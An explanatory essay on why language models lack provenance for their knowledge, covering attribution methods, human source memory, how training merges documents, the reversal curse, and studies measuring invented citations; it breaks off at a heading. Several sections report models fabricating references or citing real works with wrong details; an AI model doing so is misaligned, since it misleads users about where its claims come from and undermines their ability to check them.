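# Why language models often cannot say where they learned something, and how training and memory could record it

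## What it means for a model to know its source

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can state many facts correctly and still be unable to identify which text it learned any one of them from. It lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what process produced it.

A model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that its developer adjusts in training. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of documents. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Next comes instruction tuning, a shorter round of training on example requests and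 answers that teaches the model how to respond to people. After training, the model runs on these weights without the documents.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without consulting a document. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early demonstration of this in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which tested how well BERT, an early language model, could recall facts without further training. On one set of facts, without looking anything up, BERT gave the right top answer 10.5 per cent of the time. That is a poor score, but a conventional system for extracting such facts scored only 7.6 per cent.

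The other way a fact can enter an answer is through the context, which is the text the model reads when it answers, including the user's words. In a system with retrieval, a search program fetches documents when the question arrives and adds them to the context, so the model can take the fact from there.

When the two routes disagree, the answer usually shows which one the model used. In an example from *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), the context gives the colour as purple and the weights favour green, so an answer of "purple" points to the context. Very often, though, the routes agree, because the collections that retrieval systems search overlap with the text that developers train on, and the wording of the answer then doesn't show which route the model used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which gives the problem that name, proposes running the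 model with and without the retrieved document and comparing its internal states. This comparison detects whether the document was in the pretraining data, but it doesn't show which route a given sentence took.

### Three questions in one

"Where did you get that?" can mean which training documents caused the answer, which documents support it, or which words in the current context the model used. These questions can have very different answers, as an invented example shows. A user asks when the Velm bridge opened, and a model answers 1931. Three documents mention the bridge. Document A is a newspaper report that gives the year as 1931, document B is a blog post that copies A, and document C is a forum post that gives 1913. Suppose at first that the training data included all three and that the user supplied no documents.

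The supporting sources are easy to find because A and B state the answer, while C contradicts it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call such sources corroborative in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They define them with a function that takes a statement and a document and returns 1 if the document backs the statement and 0 if it does not. A document can back a statement by containing the same words, a fair paraphrase, or something from which the statement follows. The test does not refer to the model, so if another model also answered 1931, A and B would support that answer just as well, as would a council archive that no developer had trained on.

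A causal source is a document without which the model would have answered differently. Worledge and colleagues, who call such sources contributive, compare the actual model with a hypothetical one trained on the same data minus that document. If the hypothetical model's answer no longer supports the original answer, the document was a cause. In their example, the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An answer of "at least 3,000 kilometres" from the retrained model would no longer support that figure, but "3,475,000 meters" would.

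In the bridge example, a model retrained without document A may well still answer 1931, because B also contains the date. The same is true if only B is removed. On a strict reading, neither document is a causal source, although removing both could easily change the answer to 1913. This awkward result is probably common, because so much text on the web is copied from other text.

A softer version of the definition helps a little. It measures how much the probability of the original answer changes (strictly, the change in loss, the error score that training tries to reduce), so A and B can each receive partial responsibility even when the answer stays the same. Existing methods mostly estimate this softer quantity. Its weakness, as Worledge and colleagues point out, is that a change in loss doesn't show whether the meaning of the answer changed. Both versions also measure only the effects of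 the training data, not how one document led to another. If the newspaper had never printed its report, the blogger would have had nothing to copy, but deleting A from a dataset does not delete B.

A source can support an answer without having caused it. If A had been behind a paywall and never entered the training data, it would still support the answer and still be the better source to show a reader who wants to check it. But it could not have caused anything in this model, and the blog post would have caused the answer.

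Suppose the user pastes C, the forum post, into the context and asks again, and the model again answers 1931. It may have ignored the post and relied on its weights, or it may have misread the post and swapped two digits, in which case the answer came from a document that contradicts it. A and B support the answer either way, so checking which documents support the answer will not show where it came from.

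Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, settle such cases by removal. They delete part of the context and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

log p(answer | full context, question) − log p(answer | reduced context, question)

If deleting the forum post's sentence about 1913 makes "1931" much less likely, the model was using that sentence. If the probability hardly moves, the answer came from somewhere else, most likely the weights. Deleting every sentence in turn would take one run of the model per sentence, which is slow for long contexts, so the method deletes random subsets of sentences and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the effect of each sentence. A small number of these deletions can be enough because an answer tends to depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example, the method needed 32 deletions for a context of 98 sentences.

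However, removal has the same problem with duplicates as before. If the user had pasted A instead of C, and the weights already held 1931, deleting A might not change the answer even if the model had read it from A. So a result of "no part of the context" shows only that the model could give the same answer without the context, though it may still have used it.

### How people know where they learned something

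People can often say where they learned something, and the writer Robin Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, thinks this is why they catch their own guesses. He had asked Anthropic's model Claude how to do something with a Ruby programming library, and it gave him three methods that do not exist. Sloan would have guessed the same names, and he thinks most Ruby programmers would too. But when he searched his memory, he found no trace of having learned these methods, so the guess felt like a guess. He says each fact he knows has "some tag, some tether", though he does not claim to recall when and where he learned every one. On his account, a model has nothing like this. He compares its weights to DNA, an inheritance, and its context to a pad of notes found in a hotel room by someone who has no memory.

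Sloan's contrast matches the one psychologists draw between semantic memory, which holds general facts, and episodic memory, which holds particular events along with when, where and how they happened. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) add that episodic memory forms after a single exposure, in *Position*, a paper on memory for AI systems that act over long periods. By their comparison, current ways of writing new information into a model's weights can store facts for the long term, but none keeps the circumstances in which the model acquired them. The context does keep those circumstances, but only for as long as it lasts. Knowledge in the weights therefore looks much like semantic memory without episodic memory, and to that extent Sloan's description seems right.

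His picture of a tag is more doubtful. The standard account of how people trace their memories is the source monitoring framework, set out by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, explains that under this framework a memory typically has no label naming its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory contains. A memory rich in sights and places feels like something that happened, while one full of the effort of thinking feels like something imagined. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so concludes that it came from the radio rather than television.

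Inference of this kind can go wrong, and sometimes it uses no memory of the event at all. People may pick whichever source fits the content, as *Source memory for advertisements* explains with someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like one. (Models also produce sources that merely fit: Sloan (2025), in *The teacher lies sometimes*, asked Claude for books on an obscure subject and got six titles, none of them real, three with real authors.)

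*Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) measured how often healthy people forget where they learned something. Two experimenters read out invented facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, so that participants could not have learned them anywhere else. Later the participants answered questions about the facts and said how they knew the answers. The study distinguishes source forgetting, in which a person remembers hearing the fact in the experiment but names the wrong experimenter, from source amnesia. In source amnesia, the person recalls the fact but not that either experimenter supplied it, and attributes it to a guess or to something like a newspaper.

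| Who was tested, and when | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Outside source or guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students after 20 minutes | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students after a week | 58% | 36% | 6% |

The percentages cover only the facts that the students recalled correctly. After a week they were wrong about the source more than a third of the time, and some of their right answers must have been luck, since there were only two experimenters to choose from. When they credited an outside source, they tended to name a specific one, such as television, though interviews suggested that some of them meant this as a guess. Eight patients with severe memory disorders did far worse in a similar test, showing source amnesia after seconds or minutes on nearly 40 per cent of the facts they recalled. One of them correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said that she had read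 it in a newspaper.

People forget where they learned things, and they also remember experiences they never had. Johnson and Mitchell describe studies in which people hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" and later wrongly remember hearing "needle". In *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports*, people who repeated false details supplied only by another witness mostly said that the details came from their own memory. A commenter in the *Knowledge and memory* thread on the discussion site Hacker News objected to Sloan that brains make up memories too. Another replied that most people do nonetheless form memories of specific events.

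On the students' evidence I would side with the second commenter, except that one week is a short time. Sloan needs people only to notice whether they learned a fact at all, not to remember who taught them. The students were good at this, and even after a week they attributed 94 per cent of the facts they recalled to the experiment. A vague link to the source may also be enough. *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring* found that people often name the right source while reporting that they simply know it, without vividly remembering the occasion. But most of what an adult knows is months or years old, and Schacter and colleagues concede that source amnesia might become common in healthy people after that long. They ask who remembers being told that George Washington was the first president.

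Sloan also predicts that models will keep making things up until a new kind of model lives in the world and accumulates experiences. His argument doesn't support so strong a prediction. Noticing a guess and naming a source are separate abilities, and a system might have both without lived experience. It might notice its guesses through some other signal of uncertainty and name its sources from a written record.

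Some researchers have begun running the psychologists' tests on models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families could distinguish items they had generated from items that came from outside. The models were almost perfectly accurate when tested immediately after each item, but after a delay they did better on the outside items than on their own. However, the task tests memory of a conversation, and a model could pass it without being able to trace anything to a training document.

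### Checking, correcting and crediting

Without provenance, a reader who doubts the date of the Velm bridge has no source to consult. One good supporting source is often enough to check the date, even if the model didn't learn from it. But the reader also needs to know something about where that source got its information, because A and B look like two independent sources but are really one.

Correcting an error is harder. A post on the blog The Universe of Discourse describes the human version of the problem. The blogger remembered a good deal of a book of interviews with President Truman, then learned of credible accusations that the interviewer, Miller, had embellished some of the quotations and made up whole conversations. Now, whenever the blogger remembers a Truman remark, they have to ask whether it came from Miller, and sometimes they can only answer "maybe". A developer who learns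 that the bridge really opened in 1913 is in a similar position. If the developer deletes the newspaper report and retrains the model, the blog post is still in the training data. The developer needs to find all the causal sources and know which of them state the error, since methods for estimating causes can flag documents unrelated to the subject.

Crediting also depends on causes, at least if the aim is to pay authors for what their work contributed to a model's answers. Worledge and colleagues note that such a scheme must not miss a major contributor. In the bridge example, a scheme using the strict test could easily do so. If both A and B are in the training data, nobody gets credit. If A is behind its paywall, the blogger gets credit and the newspaper that did the reporting gets nothing.

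## How training separates a fact from its source

A developer could in principle calculate and record each training document's effect on the weights. Ordinary training computes only the combined effect of a large group of documents, changes the weights by that amount and goes on to the next group. This is probably the most basic reason that training separates facts from their sources, though how developers prepare their data also matters a good deal.

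### One training step

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program then feeds the model long runs of tokens, called sequences, in groups called batches, and changes the model's weights once per batch. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released language models, describes a version with 7 billion weights that trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in a single pass. It used sequences of 8,192 tokens and batches of about 4 million tokens, which comes to roughly 500 sequences per batch and over 1.4 million changes to the weights.

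At each position in a sequence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token | earlier tokens) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss for a whole document d is the sum over its tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on:

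L_d(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the weights together. The training program next computes the gradient of this loss, ∇L_d(θ), which is a list with one number per weight. Each number gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises, so moving every weight a little way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. For a batch of documents the update is:

θ_new = θ_old − η Σ_d ∇L_d(θ_old)

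The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In this formula, d only counts the terms being added. The model never receives d as an input, and the program does not keep it after adding up the gradients.

The Velm bridge documents illustrate what is lost. A (the newspaper report) and B (the blog post) give 1931, while C (the forum post) gives 1913. Suppose a model has only two weights, which are its scores for "1931" and "1913" as the next token after "The Velm bridge opened in". Both scores start at zero, so each year has a probability of 50 per cent, and the learning rate is 1. One gradient step on a document raises the score of the year it gives by 1 − p and lowers the other score by the same amount, where p is the model's probability for the document's year before the step.

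| Documents in the batch | Change in score for 1931 | Change in score for 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| A and B | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| A, B and C | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Training on A alone, on B alone or on all three leaves exactly the same weights, and in each case the probability of 1931 rises to about 73 per cent. Nobody who inspects the two weights afterwards can tell which of these happened, or whether the training data included the forum post. Many training programs average over the batch instead of adding, but this only changes which sets of documents produce the same weights. With averaging, A alone gives the same result as A and B together.

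Spreading the documents over several batches doesn't keep their effects separate in the final weights. Suppose A comes in one batch and B in a later one. A raises the score for 1931 by 0.5, but B raises it by only 0.27, because the model's error is smaller by then. If B had come first, it would have had the larger effect, but the final weights would have been identical. Common optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into updates), such as Adam, make the effects even harder to separate because they carry part of the earlier gradients into each new update.

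In a real model, exact coincidences like the one in the table should be rare, because A and B differ in wording and would change billions of weights in slightly different ways. Someone with the training data and enough computing power can estimate some of the separate terms afterwards, using methods such as influence functions. But the model doesn't carry out this calculation when it answers a question. For the model to name the newspaper, its weights have to make the newspaper's name a likely continuation of the user's question, and they will do so only if something in the training text pushed them that way.

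### Source details that the model never has to predict

Developers often remove source details from the text before training. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes a medical language model whose developers removed the author list from the start of each research article and the bibliography from the end. They said that learning the patterns in those parts could make the model worse at writing human-like prose. They kept citations within the text, but replaced bare reference numbers with the cited paper's title and its main author's surname.

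As a result, the model can learn from an article which papers the article cites, but not who wrote it. The article's title may still appear in another article that cites it, next to the claim it supports. A model that learned the claim only from the citing article could then correctly name the cited article as a supporting source, even if the cited article was never in the training data.

Other developers clean their text for similar reasons. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) removes the references, acknowledgments, appendices and funding statements from each paper, partly so that the text won't point to material the model never receives. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model clean scientific books and papers by deleting metadata (descriptive details about a document), website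 navigation and scanning errors, all of which they class as "non-educational noise". Models trained on the cleaned text scored slightly higher, by an average of 0.38 points across a range of tests, but the cleaning also repaired broken equations and tables, so it isn't clear whether deleting metadata helped.

Some developers keep some source information in the training text. *SwissBERT* (2023) describes a model trained on Swiss news, with bylines removed but the outlet's name and the date placed in front of each article. However, the training loss may exclude such details. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90 per cent of training, but calculates the loss only on the document's own tokens. The model can therefore use the domain to predict the text, but is not trained to predict the domain. In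 preliminary experiments, including the domain in the loss slightly hurt performance.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried putting the full web address before the text and after it. When the address came first and was excluded from the loss, their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. When the address came last and was included in the loss, so that the model learned to predict it, the average score over nine tests was 46.8, compared with 46.7 for standard training and 47.7 with the address first. These tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the second model could name the address behind a fact. The results do suggest why few developers would try to find out, since the placement that saves computing time doesn't teach the model to name addresses.

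A title or byline that survives the cleaning can still be separated from the facts below it. Training sequences usually have a fixed length, so developers commonly join documents of varying lengths end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. *PA1-OPD* (2026), for example, takes its training text in contiguous blocks of 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 English words. If the newspaper's report on the Velm bridge is the last item on a long page, its headline and byline may fall in one block and the year 1931 in the next, where the model predicts the year without them. Fan and colleagues avoid this by attaching the metadata to every piece of a long document.

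Joining documents can also place the wrong name near a fact. A block may hold the end of a cookery column, with the columnist's name, followed directly by the blog post about the bridge. Unless the developer prevents the model from using one document while predicting the next, the nearest name to the fact is the columnist's. Whether the developer does this also matters for the citation methods covered later.

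### Learning in one direction

Suppose that none of this happens. The newspaper's name stands directly before the report, in the same sequence, and counts towards the loss. The model still learns the link in an unhelpful direction, because it predicts from left to right. The probability that training raises splits into two terms:

log p(source and text) = log p(source) + log p(text | source)

The first term teaches the model how often each source turns up, and the second teaches it what text tends to follow each source. Someone who asks "Where did you get that?" needs p(source | text). Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

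p(source | text) = p(text | source) × p(source) / p(text)

A program could try to identify a text's likely source by putting each name from a long list of sources in front of the text and comparing the probabilities the model then assigns to the text. A model has no obvious way to run this comparison while it writes an answer.

The best-known evidence that direction matters comes from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). They made up facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset). Thirty facts had the name first and another 30 had the description first, each in 30 wordings. When the description had come first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the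 description. When the name had come first, as a source comes before its text, the model gave the right description half the time when given the name, but never the right name when given the description. It assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given those same parents, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. They also found that models can easily reverse a fact that is in the context, so the problem comes from how training stores facts in the weights. A model that has just read "Velm Gazette: the bridge opened in 1931" can tell the user which paper gave the date, but it may not be able to if it saw that line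 only in training.

Later research has partly explained the failure and found ways to reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes it in part to the training objective. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a very simplified model, training on facts in one direction leaves every candidate answer to the reverse question with the same score, because the reverse link depends on separate weights that this training does not teach to distinguish the candidates. Adding seemingly uninformative sentences to the data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", raised the accuracy of a real model with a billion weights on reverse questions from near zero to about 50 per cent.

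A more direct solution is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in its normal order and with the word order reversed, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reverse questions. They argue that ordinary training won't fix the problem even with trillions of tokens, because most facts still appear rarely. A rare fact may never appear in the other order.

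In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested why such cures work. They trained models to fill in blanked-out words, after which the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model answered 45 per cent of reverse questions about fictional celebrities correctly. When they changed the training so that the model never had to predict the first-named item, accuracy fell to zero, and the same happened on two other datasets. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse appeared to be stored as two separate entries.

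None of these experiments used documents and their sources, so applying the results to provenance is an inference, though it seems a safe one. If a model can't get from a film to its director without having had to predict the director in training, it probably can't get from a date to a newspaper without similar training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) still lists reverse questions among the cases where newer models are likely to fail.

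Even if a model could reverse statements perfectly, that would not be enough to identify where it learned a fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid reverse question. If documents A and B both give 1931, the question "Which document gives 1931?" has two right answers, and finding both would not show the model which of them had changed its weights.

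Ordinary text sometimes states a fact before its source, which is the useful order because the model then has to predict the source from the fact. For example, people write "the bridge opened in 1931, according to the Gazette", and agencies sign their reports at the end. How often this happens for a given fact depends on the habits of those who wrote about it, and it surely happens more for famous sources than for obscure ones.

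### Traces of when the model learned something

Training leaves some trace of when a model learned a fact, even though it doesn't record where the fact came from. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for this trace by controlling the order of training. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when each was born, and replaced every name with a meaningless code so that the model couldn't draw on its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on one group after another.

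They then gave the model questions about these people and examined its activations, the numbers it computes while reading. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe was tested on people who were not in its training data, so it must have detected a general difference between early and late learning. Groups closer together in time were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

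A model can also learn to report this signal. In a simpler version of the experiment with two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer which training stage a code came from. It was right 79.8 per cent of the time for codes not used in this fine-tuning, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So both the model and an outside observer can use the information. It remains an open question whether a model ever uses it without such training.

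It is less clear what the signal measures, but it appears to be some blend of how recently and how much the model trained on a subject. Training the model again on one of the earlier groups moved that group to the "most recent" end of the scale, so the signal doesn't mark the first encounter. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 also made it look more recent. After 30 further passes over all the groups mixed together, the probe could still tell the first group from the last with 63 per cent accuracy, although the model had seen all of them equally recently. Differences in the model's confidence don't seem to explain the effect fully.

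In a smaller test that was the most telling for provenance, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages but asked different questions in each, such as date of birth in one and occupation in the other. The probe then had to identify when the model had trained on a particular question, rather than on a particular person. Its accuracy was only about 60 per cent, and the signal vanished after mixed training. The model therefore retains a fairly durable trace of how recently it learned about a subject, but only a very weak trace of the individual piece of text.

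Their experiments used models of at most 8 billion weights and an artificial dataset presented in separate blocks. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary pretraining also leaves models giving slightly more probability to text from late in training than to text from early on, even when the developer had shuffled the data. They call this palimpsestic memorization, after parchments that were scraped and written over but still faintly show the older writing.

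The correlation between a text's place in the training order and the probability the model gives it is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, and noise hides it in any single text. It becomes clear over as many as a million short snippets, so a developer who has kept the ordered list of training data can use it to show that someone else's model derives from their own. The method also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of one research model, which said the model had trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. The correlations strongly suggest that its developers used the version with duplicates. The method provides provenance for a whole model, but not for any one fact in it.

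An earlier result seemed to rule this out. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of models for studying training, found that the passages its models had memorized were spread evenly through the training order. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) argues that this test was too strict because it counted only passages that a model could reproduce word for word. Potts co-wrote Kuditipudi and colleagues' paper, so he is not a neutral judge, but his explanation is plausible because a yes-or-no count could easily miss so slight a change in probability.

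Potts also reports an experiment in which Huang inserted a passage once into the continued training of OLMo-2 7B. The model's loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 over the next 25 steps, then rose as the effect faded, settling between 2.50 and 2.55 for the rest of the 200 steps. Without the insertion, it stayed near 2.74. Potts links the delay before the low point to the way the optimiser carries old gradients forward. The passage was therefore still taking effect for 25 steps while the model trained on entirely different documents.

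### Why knowing when is not knowing where

A training date would identify a source only if different sources arrived at different times. In pretraining they mostly don't, since developers shuffle the data and a single batch can hold news reports, forum posts and computer code. If Olmo 3 had learned the date of the Velm bridge in pretraining, the exact batch would narrow the source down to about 500 sequences, many of which might contain several documents. The model would still need the developer's log of the training order, which is not in the weights, to identify those documents. Actual signals of training time are far coarser than a batch number, and the one in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments is tied mainly to the subject and hardly at all to the document.

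Copies can also make the date misleading. Suppose the newspaper report comes early in training and the blog post comes late. In the two-weight model, the newspaper report would account for most of the change in the score for 1931, because the error was larger when it arrived. But further training on a subject makes the subject look recent, so the date would point to the blog post.

Timing is more useful when a developer trains on one source at a time. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its own treatment guidelines as the last step of training. An internal signal that a drug appeared recently in training could help the model distinguish the guidelines from its pretraining data. The hospital would have to train the model to report that signal and connect it with the word "guidelines". Even then, if the pretraining data also covered the drug, the model might attribute a dose to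 the guidelines that it had learned from a web forum.

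## What models say when asked for a source

A model has little record of where it learned a fact, but it will usually name a source if a user asks for one. Without retrieval, it writes the reference as it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another.

### Writing a reference from memory

Suppose a user asks for a scholarly article that gives the opening date of the Velm bridge. References usually start with an author, so the model first predicts a surname, favouring names that appear near writing about bridges and local history. Say it writes "Hartley". It then predicts a year that suits Hartley and the subject, a title that suits the author and the year, and a journal that prints articles with such titles. The probability of the whole reference is the product of these steps:

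p(reference | question) = p(author | question) × p(year | question, author) × p(title | question, author, year) × p(journal | question, author, year, title)

Each term measures how well one part fits the question and the parts already written. So every part of Hartley's article can be likely even though nobody wrote the article. If a real reference appeared many times in the training data, its first few words make the rest by far the most likely continuation, and the model gets it right. For a rare reference, many titles may be about equally likely, and the model still has to pick one.

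Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine openly released models for computer science papers on 50 topics and checked 108,000 references against a bibliographic database, with a web search for doubtful cases. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the better models, had to list 15 papers at a time, it got 40 per cent of the titles right, 41 per cent of the years, 39 per cent of the journals or conferences and only 13 per cent of the author lists. Eight per cent of the references were right in every part, including the DOI (a code that identifies an article). If the successes were independent of one another, fewer than 1 per cent would have had even the title, year, journal or conference, and authors all right. The correct parts tend to occur in the same references, as they would if the model had learned some references whole and was making up the others.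 Accuracy was also highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that, so the models seem to list the papers they know first and then keep adding references after those run out.

### Four kinds of error

The model may invent the document, as with Hartley's article, or it may name a real document and get the details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Both errors appear in published papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a check of computing education papers that found 30 references with fabricated details in 14 papers. One reference had a title that the researchers could not find anywhere. Another had a real title from a 2023 conference, but every author was wrong and no paper in the proceedings began on the page given.

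A model can also give an accurate reference to a real document that doesn't support the claim. If it names the forum post as its source for 1931, a search will find the post, but only someone who reads it will notice that it gives 1913.

The hardest error to detect is citing a document that supports the claim but isn't where the model learned it. For example, a model may have learned a date from a blog post but cite the paywalled newspaper report that the post mentions. A reader who looks up the report will find the date there, and nobody can identify the error without access to the training data.

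Most published rates concern only the first two errors. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent test, does not cover the last, though its name might suggest that it does. It uses "source memory" to mean the facts stored in a model's weights. It sorts errors into wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions, none of which covers where the model learned a fact.

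### How often models invent references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 subjects and then searched for all 636 works it cited. They concluded that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist.

How often a model invents references depends on the subject as well as the model. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on three psychiatric conditions. According to Naser's summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the model invented 6 per cent of its references on major depressive disorder but up to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions.

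Newer studies use programs to check far more references. Naser asked ten small and mid-sized models for papers in four fields and scored each reference out of 100 for its resemblance to records in three databases. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 the abstract and publication details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on questions about Thai law and checks every section of a statute they cite against the statute book. The models in the table below had no search tool.

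| Study | Model | References checked | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | GPT-5 mini | 3,555 papers | Score below 80 | 11.4% |
| Naser | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 papers | Score below 80 | 56.8% |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 20,000 papers | No acceptable match | 12.4% |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 19,986 papers | No acceptable match | 6.8% |
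| *NitiBench+* | Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 sections of Thai law | No such section | 1 section |
| *NitiBench+* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 sections of Thai law | No such section | None |

Some of the newest models got near-perfect results on Thai law, but the test is also easier to pass. A statute reference consists of a law's name and a section number, so a model can name the right law but cite the wrong section and still pass, as long as that section exists. Even so, the 33 models tested invented 19,815 references in total, and about four-fifths of these named a law that does not exist.

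The failure rates for papers depend heavily on what counts as a match. When Naser lowered the passing score from 80 to 65, Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate fell from 56.8 to 22.8 per cent, while GPT-5 mini's fell only from 11.4 to 9.3 per cent. He also had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged about 95 per cent of them genuine. The lower rates are therefore probably closer to the share of documents that the models invented.

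Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references, since only 6 per cent of the failures resembled no record. I doubt his scoring can support this. The title counts for 60 points, the authors for 20 and the year for 20. An invented title that shares three words in ten with a real one, with the right authors and year, would score 58, and he would class the reference as a corrupted version of a real paper. But the model could just as well have made up a new title from the field's usual words.

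Some references stay unresolved because failing to find a match doesn't prove that the work doesn't exist. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), checks confirmed 23.5 per cent of GPT-4o's references, classed 28.1 per cent as fabricated and left 48.4 per cent unresolved. Counting every unconfirmed reference as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate to 76.5 per cent. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) gives some idea of what unresolved references contain. In that study, a model with web search looked for 100 of GPT-5.1's references that had matched no database record. It classed 79 as inaccurate or invented, and the other 21 were real papers that the first check had missed.

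In one test of ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines, wrong details were more common than invented documents. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version invented 195 of 2,736 references (7 per cent), but that fewer than half of the references were right in all seven details checked. Studies disagree on which details are wrong most often. GPT-4o got the DOI wrong in 36 per cent of its real references on mental health and the author list wrong in only 15 per cent, whereas author lists were the least accurate detail for all nine models that Chen and colleagues tested. The results differ partly because the GPT-4o figures leave out invented papers.

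As the table shows, GPT-5.5 did better when it reasoned more before answering, though perhaps partly because this steered it towards better-known papers. Training a model on examples of reasoning can make its answers less accurate. Chen and colleagues found that a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model got 2.9 per cent of references fully right in lists of 15, while a version trained on another model's written reasoning got 0.4 per cent. When Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on worked mathematics problems, its error rate on questions that tested for missing knowledge rose from 12 to 30 per cent.

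Giving a model a search tool reduces invented citations but doesn't always eliminate them. In *NitiBench+*, all 13 proprietary models invented almost no statute sections when they had a search tool, but some small models that rarely or never used it still invented around a fifth of theirs. Models given a list of papers to cite from hardly ever cite anything else. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2 per cent of any model's citations matched nothing on the list.

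Web addresses are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, most of them with web search, on 100 research questions. It counted an address as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The rate ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which writes long reports after many searches. Some of these pages may have existed without being archived. The count leaves out live pages that don't support the claim, which a later section covers.

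### Why models guess

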